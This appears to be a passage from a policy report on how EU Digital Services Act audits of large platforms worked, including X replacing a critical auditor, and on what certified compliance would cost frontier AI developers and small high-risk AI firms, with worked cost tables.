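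Each company on the list pays for a yearly audit of its duties under the Act. The duties include dealing with reports of illegal content, protecting minors, explaining how it recommends posts and assessing "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. The companies found auditors easily. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). This supports the view that a legal mandate brings auditors into a market quickly, although most of them were accountants and used accountants' methods.

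For each duty, the auditor chooses one of three opinions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
- **Negative:** it did not comply.

An auditor without enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, which is called a "disclaimer of opinion". If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then explains in a second published report what it has done about the recommendations or why it rejects them.

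### What the negative findings add up to

KPMG counted the results of the first two rounds of audits, in its *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive overall, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
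| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Individual duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |

Almost every platform fails overall because failing one duty can be enough to fail the whole audit. A platform with 80 duties would fail about five of them at the average rate of negative opinions in 2025. The overall opinion therefore doesn't show whether a platform had one late report or serious failures, so readers have to look at the individual duties.

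The fall from 11% to 6% suggests that platforms fixed some of what auditors had criticised. For example, negative opinions on the public ad archives that platforms must keep fell from about 63% to 19%. But negative opinions on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported rose from 15% to 43%.

These averages warrant caution. The three percentages for individual duties add up to 100 in each year, so they appear to leave out every duty on which the auditor declined to give an opinion. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the largest share in 2025. Its second report rated whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each rating to every duty in that article, so one negative rating could count several times. KPMG also audits platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement.

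*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December that some companies had yet to publish their third-round reports, and that the reports do not establish whether platforms keep their users safe.

### How auditors handled undefined terms

Most of the first-round auditors used ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard that BABL AI recommends for AI. The standard covers how to gather evidence, but not what the vaguer phrases in the Digital Services Act (DSA) mean. Deloitte found that platforms had interpreted terms differently, so the benchmarks varied significantly between platforms.

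One example is the duty not to show minors advertisements based on profiling, which applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors of four platforms dealt with such terms. For Facebook, EY took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had stated. A 13-year-old who entered an adult's birth date would therefore count as an adult, and Facebook could pass the audit without trying to find out the user's real age. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the company separates minors from adults, but the public report gave no error rate and did not explain the method.

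TikTok seems to have received a worse audit result because its auditor was candid about gaps in its evidence. KPMG said it could not determine whether TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system, and it gave a negative conclusion. YouTube passed after EY compared its recommendations before and after changing the settings, a test that provides little evidence about the rest of the year. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, so EY may have had better evidence than it published. But readers of those reports could not have told whether YouTube passed because it had better controls or because its auditor was less demanding.

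Auditors also disagreed about how to treat a duty that could not yet apply. One duty concerned outside bodies that settle disputes between platforms and users, but the Commission had not yet published its list of these bodies. The auditor of the fashion retailer Zalando declined to give an opinion on this duty, while others left it out of the audit or rated it positive. On another duty, concerning paid promotions by influencers, DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that all eight platforms it compared had passed, although their auditors apparently understood the duty differently.

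The Act is vaguest about systemic risks, and Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedures in that area. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three audits recommended a clearer policy for deciding when an assessment is needed. None of the three said that a particular feature should have been assessed, since the auditor would first have had to decide what "critical" means. An auditor in Illinois will have the same problem with the phrase "substantially complied".

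More precise rules can help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient. The guidelines are not binding, but most companies now compare their practices with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. In the latest round of audits, the consulting firm FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The guidelines may not be the only reason, because FTI was stricter than its competitors before they existed.

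Better tests would also help. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test the system itself by creating accounts that behave like real users and recording what the platform shows them. An auditor could set up 100 accounts that claim to be adults but behave like 14-year-olds, and another 100 that behave like adults, then compare the advertisements each group sees.

### When auditors declined to answer

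Nine of the first 19 platforms received several disclaimers of opinion. Many of these resulted from guidance by the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms, rather than from a company withholding evidence. The group advises auditors in many cases not to judge a duty that the Commission is already investigating.

The group's reason is that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Both concerns are understandable, but an auditor could give a conclusion based on the available evidence and warn readers that the Commission might know more. When auditors decline to give one, people get no independent opinion on the subjects where they most need it.

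Auditors gave no opinion on some issues that the Commission later pursued. In the first round, they gave none on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had handled systemic risks. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. KPMG also gave no opinion on whether TikTok protected minors adequately. MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accused TikTok in July 2026 of failing to protect minors adequately.

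These auditors neither wrongly passed the platforms nor warned anyone. The Commission's decisions will seldom contradict auditors who avoid whatever it is investigating, so a lack of contradictions is not evidence of good audits. EY's acceptance of users' stated ages at Facebook may be the closest thing to a mistaken pass. The Commission's guidelines have since rejected that approach for the closely related duty to keep minors safe.

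### How X replaced a critical auditor

X, formerly Twitter, chose FTI for its first audit. FTI ignored the accounting firms' guidance and was the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce that assessment.

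X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second audit. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation and no negative opinion on any other duty, but it rated X negative overall because of the number of investigations.

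That audit came out in late November 2025. On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including those on its advertising archive. Someone who had read the list of individual opinions would not have expected the fine.

A company can have good reasons to change auditors, and some European laws require regular changes. AliExpress also changed its auditor. But X replaced an auditor that had criticised it with one that could be expected not to address the same subjects, and the DSA did not prevent this. Critics of the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act fear that companies will choose lenient auditors in this way, and X did so under close public scrutiny. Because the DSA requires publication, researchers could at least compare X's two reports.

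### What gave the audits force

The European audits have a stronger regulator than New York's. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) puts total fines so far at €870 million. AliExpress and Temu account for 86% of this, which implies a fine of roughly €200 million for Temu.

The Commission conducts its own investigations and did not need an auditor's finding to fine X, whose auditor, BDO, had withheld its opinion. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information, 15 of which led to investigations. The audits may have helped its staff decide what to investigate, but there is little public evidence of this. The fines also might not stand. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has joined X's attempt to overturn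 its penalty.

A frontier developer will soon go through these audits. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for meeting the extra duties. OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor. The audit will cover matters such as illegal content and the protection of minors, but it will not be a full examination of OpenAI's safety framework. If the Commission opens a DSA investigation into ChatGPT, the auditor may decline to give an opinion on the subject under investigation.

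The Commission could stop this practice by telling auditors to reach a conclusion based on the evidence they have. By December 2025 it had not formally addressed the question. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week consultation on how well the DSA is working, in which critics of the audits can ask for such a rule.

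## What certified compliance costs a developer

A developer that only publishes its safety principles pays to write them and to carry out the tests and safeguards it chooses to promise, and it can change the document if a promise becomes too expensive. Certified compliance also requires a developer to pay an outside auditor, collect evidence for them, fix the problems they find and accept the consequences of a written report. The auditor's fee is the most visible cost, but often not the largest.

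### Fees and official estimates

The best estimates for frontier AI, from Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, run from $300,000 for a limited audit to several million dollars a year for the most thorough. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, had earlier estimated that an AI audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024). A financial audit of a very large company can cost far more. Enron paid about $25 million for one in 2000.

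ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates seem to have no public price list, and certifiers usually quote each client separately. A company that wants AIUC-1 certification has to budget for quarterly tests and a separate auditor, such as Schellman.

Official estimates have been a poor guide to the full cost. In 2020, before the EU adopted the DSA, officials expected a very large platform to pay €55,000 to €545,000 a year for its audit, and €300,000 to €3.5 million for all its extra duties. The European Commission's internal reviewers had already found the cost assessment in an earlier draft "insufficient" (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2020).

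Meta (2024) reports that more than 40 of its staff spent over 20,000 hours on the first audit of Facebook and Instagram, which is about eleven people working full-time for a year. At an assumed €100 an hour, their time cost €2 million, nearly twice the highest official estimate for two audits, and the auditor's fee is extra. Staff have to find the documents and answer the auditor's questions, so an estimate that excludes their time leaves out a large part of the cost. However, the officials may not have meant to count the company's own staff, and Meta has an interest in looking thorough.

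The gap was probably wider for the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on how the largest technology companies treat their competitors. The Commission expected it to cost those companies about €10 million a year in total, according to Truth on the Market's *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (2025), which is very critical of the law. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* puts the cost to American companies alone at roughly $1 billion a year, and the cost of the DSA at $750 million. CCIA represents technology companies that want lighter rules, and its figures cover everything these laws require, not only audits. Even if its figure for the Digital Markets Act were ten times too high, the official estimate would still have been much too low.

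Companies may also have to pay the regulator. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million in supervisory fees in 2024, and that several of them went to court over the fees. Illinois will make large frontier developers help pay to run its scheme, as Cooley notes.

### Costs inside the company

Hugging Face told NTIA that the cost of an AI evaluation depends on technical expertise, legal expertise, knowledge of how people will use the system, data preparation and computing. Most of these are labor. Computing matters more for frontier models than for most other software because the tests are long and the auditor has to repeat them. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but think rising stakes may justify spending more on computing, which could cancel the saving.

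Secure access means giving an outsider sensitive information without letting it leak. A developer might provide monitored laptops, a room on its premises, and a test environment in which its own staff cannot watch the auditor. It might also divide the audit team so that only a few members see the most sensitive files. Export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the material, so the developer may have to pay more for an auditor whose staff are allowed to see it.

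The cost of repairs depends on what the auditor finds. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram found five partial failures in 2024. One was probably cheap to fix: Meta's advertising archive did not explain why the company had taken down certain advertisements. A frontier developer whose auditor finds that some internal agents run without monitoring might have to rebuild part of its systems.

These repairs are at least partly a cost of keeping the developer's own commitments. A developer that promised to monitor every agent should have paid for the monitoring anyway, and the audit only stops it from saving money by breaking its promise. Meta had more than 1,000 people developing ways to comply with the DSA, while about 40 dealt with the auditor. The larger group's work is a cost of the law's duties rather than of outside checks, so critics who object to that cost are objecting to the duties.

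Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate. A report that records failures can help a regulator or someone suing the company, so lawyers will want to read drafts and prepare staff for interviews. The law firm Cooley advises developers to review how the audit is covered by legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential. Privilege may protect a lawyer's advice about a weakness, but it is unlikely to protect a report that the law requires the company to publish.

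### A frontier developer under the Illinois law

The table assumes that a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue hires an auditor for a fairly thorough examination, more thorough than Illinois law clearly requires. The fee is the lowest figure Brundage and colleagues give for a level 2 audit, and the staff hours come from Meta. Everything else in the table is an assumption.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
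|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | A level 2 audit | $1 million |
| Computing | 20,000 agent tests at $50 each | $1 million |
| Staff time | 20,000 hours at $150 an hour | $3 million |
| Secure access | A room, monitored laptops and a separate test environment | $0.5 million |
| Repairs | Ten engineers for six months, at $400,000 a year each | $2 million |
| Legal exposure | $0.5 million for lawyers, plus a 2-percentage-point higher chance of losing a $100 million case | $2.5 million |
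| **Total** | | **$10 million** |

Staff time is the largest item, at three times the auditor's fee. Meta's audit covered two services and dozens of duties, so 20,000 hours may be too many for an audit of one safety framework, but frontier AI engineers may cost more than $150 an hour. The legal figure is the least certain. If the report made the company 10 percentage points more likely to lose the same case, legal exposure would cost $10.5 million, more than all the other items combined. The total in the table is 0.1% of the developer's revenue.

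There is no line for delay because the Illinois audit is yearly and does not have to come before a release. The company might still hold back a model to fix something the auditor found. Its sales are about $192 million a week, but a week's delay would cost far less than that because customers would keep paying for the existing models. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay would affect about $19 million of extra sales. If customers made half of those purchases later, the company would lose a little under $10 million in sales but save the cost of running the new model for that week.

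Even so, one week's delay would cost about as much as the rest of the audit. The delay could cost much more if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. If customers who account for 1% of the company's revenue switched to the competitor for a year, the company would lose $100 million. This helps explain why developers give testers days instead of weeks, and why they might accept a yearly audit more readily than a law that made them wait for an auditor's approval.

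### The fine against a day's sales

The highest Illinois fine is $3 million, for a second or later violation. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $3 million in roughly half an hour. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company of that size, or about eleven days of sales.

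This comparison with revenue overstates how easily OpenAI could pay, because the company still loses money. Illinois can also fine a company for each violation. Ten violations, the first at $1 million and the others at $3 million each, would cost $28 million, or about five hours of OpenAI's revenue.

More worryingly, the developer in the example would spend $10 million to comply but could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation. If the state treated a missing audit as one violation, skipping the audit would be cheaper, even with the $3 million fine in later years. The attorney general could argue that failing to publish the audit summary was a separate violation, but complying would still cost more than the fines. A large developer will probably comply anyway, because openly ignoring the law would alarm its customers and give lawmakers a reason to write a stricter one. A little-known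 company, or one that already has a poor reputation, has less reason to comply.

### A small firm with one high-risk product

The costs look very different for a small European firm. Suppose a company with €2 million in yearly sales wants to sell the voice software described earlier, which needs a certificate from a notified body.

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. A supporting study separately estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The table uses a setup cost near the bottom of that range, for a firm that has no such system yet. The table's other figures are assumptions.

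| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body's fee | 20 days at €1,500 a day | €30,000 |
| Computing and test data | New recordings in several accents | €10,000 |
| Staff time | 800 hours at €50 an hour | €40,000 |
| Secure access | A protected computer for the assessor | €5,000 |
| Quality management system | Set up from nothing | €200,000 |
| Repairs | Retraining the software | €40,000 |
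| Delay | Three months at €80,000 in sales a month, a third of them lost for good | €80,000 |
| Legal exposure | A lawyer's review | €15,000 |
| **Total** | | **€420,000** |

The quality management system accounts for nearly half the total cost, and the notified body's fee for only 7%. A firm that could legally assess itself would still need the quality management system, the tests and most of the repairs. The outside check adds €125,000, which covers the fee, the secure computer, the delay and perhaps a quarter of the staff time.

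Delay is the cost most likely to grow. If every notified body had a long queue and the firm had to wait a year, it would lose €320,000 in sales on the same assumptions, and delay would become its largest cost. Training more certifiers could therefore help small firms more than lowering fees would.

In total the firm would spend 21% of its yearly sales, compared with 0.1% for the frontier developer. Most of this is a first-year cost, but the firm would then have to maintain the system, pay for periodic audits and eventually renew the certificate.

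### What a developer gets in return

A developer may recover some of the cost of an audit through lower insurance premiums. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the podcast episode with AIUC's founders, notes that most insurance policies do not explicitly address AI risks, so a company may not know whether its policy covers an AI accident. If the frontier developer in the example paid $50 million a year for explicit AI cover and a good audit earned it a 10% discount, it would save $5 million, half the cost of the audit. A bad audit could raise the premium instead.

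Public contracts could be worth more. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. They also want suppliers to be required to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The profit from a single contract worth $40 million a year, at a 25% margin, would then pay for the example audit. Private customers can set the same requirements, and customer demand is already the main reason to buy an AIUC-1 certificate.

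Cooley expects outside verification to increase investors' confidence too. A company that borrows $10 billion to build data centres would save $10 million a year if its interest rate were 0.1 percentage points lower. Nobody has yet shown that safety audits lower AI developers' interest rates, and a candid report might frighten lenders. Lenders could still use the report to charge careless companies higher rates than careful ones.

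For now, certified compliance brings a developer little legal benefit. California's SB 813 only lets a court consider an audit, the Illinois law gives no immunity to a company that passes, and the FRONTIER Act would protect the verifier instead of the developer. The EU's presumption of compliance is a greater benefit, but most of the harmonised standards it depends on are unfinished. Elsewhere, a developer mainly gets a dated record of the care it took, which helps in court only if it is a good one.

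One public contract or a slightly lower interest rate could cover the cost for a large frontier developer. The small firm gets the right to sell its product, and the other returns would be worth nothing to it without that right.

### Whether audits reward companies for promising less

The Illinois law gives a company a legal reason to write "may" instead of "will" in its framework. Cost is a second reason, because the company has to keep evidence that it fulfilled each precise promise.

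European experience suggests that the problem can persist even when the law sets the duties. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined their own compliance benchmarks. The audit report on Zalando makes the company responsible for interpreting unclear requirements and developing benchmarks where needed. Some of this is unavoidable, because management has to decide how to comply before anyone can check. But a company that chooses an easy benchmark has less work and a better chance of passing.

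One remedy is to require auditors to report vagueness as a finding. *AI Audits*, a 2025 research memo that compares several audit laws and bills, describes two bills that would have done this, Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668. Both would have required the auditor to identify any part of a developer's safety protocol that was too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. The law that Illinois eventually passed does not list this among the required contents of an audit report. Adding it would cost very little, since the auditor has to read every promise anyway, and a company that wrote "may" throughout its protocol would be criticized for each unclear passage.

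That would not stop a company from making a clear but weak promise, such as one hour of outside testing before each release. To prevent this, the auditor needs criteria other than the company's own promises. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against regulations and industry best practices as well as its own policies. *AI Audits* recommends measuring results, such as how often incidents happen and how quickly the company detects and repairs them. A company can't improve those numbers by rewording its framework, though it might record fewer incidents by looking for them less carefully.

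Some customers and insurers would probably punish weak promises if they could compare frameworks easily. But the people most at risk from a catastrophe may not be the company's customers, so the market is a weak substitute for a legal minimum. The objection is a good reason to set such a minimum but not to give up audits, because without them a company can make a strong promise and break it without anyone finding out.

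### Whether fixed costs favour large companies

Much of an audit's cost does not depend on the company's size. If the example audit cost every company $10 million, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, 2% for one with $500 million and 20% for one with $50 million. A large company could therefore support an audit law partly because the law would hurt its smaller competitors more.

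Revenue thresholds are meant to prevent this. Under Illinois's $500 million threshold, the company with $50 million would pay nothing. A company just above the threshold would pay the full cost, but that would be 2% of its revenue, which is unlikely to ruin a business that can afford to train frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would cover companies with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years, but only if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. An audit costing $10 million a year would add at most 3% to that spending.

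A threshold based on something other than money can cover an organisation that has much less of it. The DSA counts users, so it applies to Wikipedia, which Le Taurillon's *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act* describes as the only very large platform hosted by a non-profit. One reason to count users is that a popular site can do harm whether or not it makes money. A revenue threshold may exempt a small laboratory whose model is as dangerous as a large company's. A lawmaker who wants to cover that laboratory without bankrupting it could lower the threshold and subsidise the audit.

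The objection is much stronger against the EU's product rules, which have no revenue threshold. The Act requires notified bodies to charge smaller firms less, and it simplifies parts of the quality management system for the smallest. In the example, halving the notified body's fee would save only €15,000 of the €420,000. A free template for the quality management system could save more. NTIA lists similar suggestions, including shared work on audit standards, help from governments or trade associations, and audits that build on checks the company already does. NTIA also records the reply that audit costs are modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system, which is true of frontier models but not of a small firm's only product.

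Repeated audits under different laws would make the disadvantage worse. *AI Audits* suggests that a developer keep one file of evidence, based on the report that the EU's code of practice already calls for, and add whatever each American state requires. If three states each required a separate $10 million audit, the developer would pay $30 million. Reusing one audit and spending $1 million on each of the other two states would reduce the total to $12 million. This works only if regulators accept the same evidence, so they would have to agree on at least the period an audit covers and the form of the report.

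### Who pays when outsiders cannot check

A developer that goes without an external audit saves the cost of one, but the problems it would have found may harm other people or cost them money. *AI Audits* argues that dropping regular audits shifts risk to the public and leaves regulators to work out what happened after something goes wrong, often from poor records. Taxpayers fund most of those investigations unless the government charges the industry, as the EU does.

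The memo mentions a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers around the world in 2024. Estimates of the insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. The incident shows how one company's mistake can cost its customers and their insurers money, although it was not a case of a missing audit, and an outsider might not have caught the error. Similarly, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models but still had to deal with the break-in.

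Careful developers also lose out when insurers and customers can't tell which companies keep their promises. Insurers and customers then have to treat every company alike, so a careful one pays for safeguards without getting a lower premium or more business.

Whether an audit is worth its cost to society depends on how much it reduces the risk. A $10 million audit would break even if it cut the chance of a $1 billion accident that year by one percentage point, which is a lot to expect from an examination of documents. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of one hundredth of a percentage point would be enough. These are only break-even thresholds, because no one has measured the effect of frontier audits on either kind of accident. The developer weighs the cost differently because it pays for the whole audit, while most of the losses from a large enough disaster would fall on people who could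 never recover them from the company.
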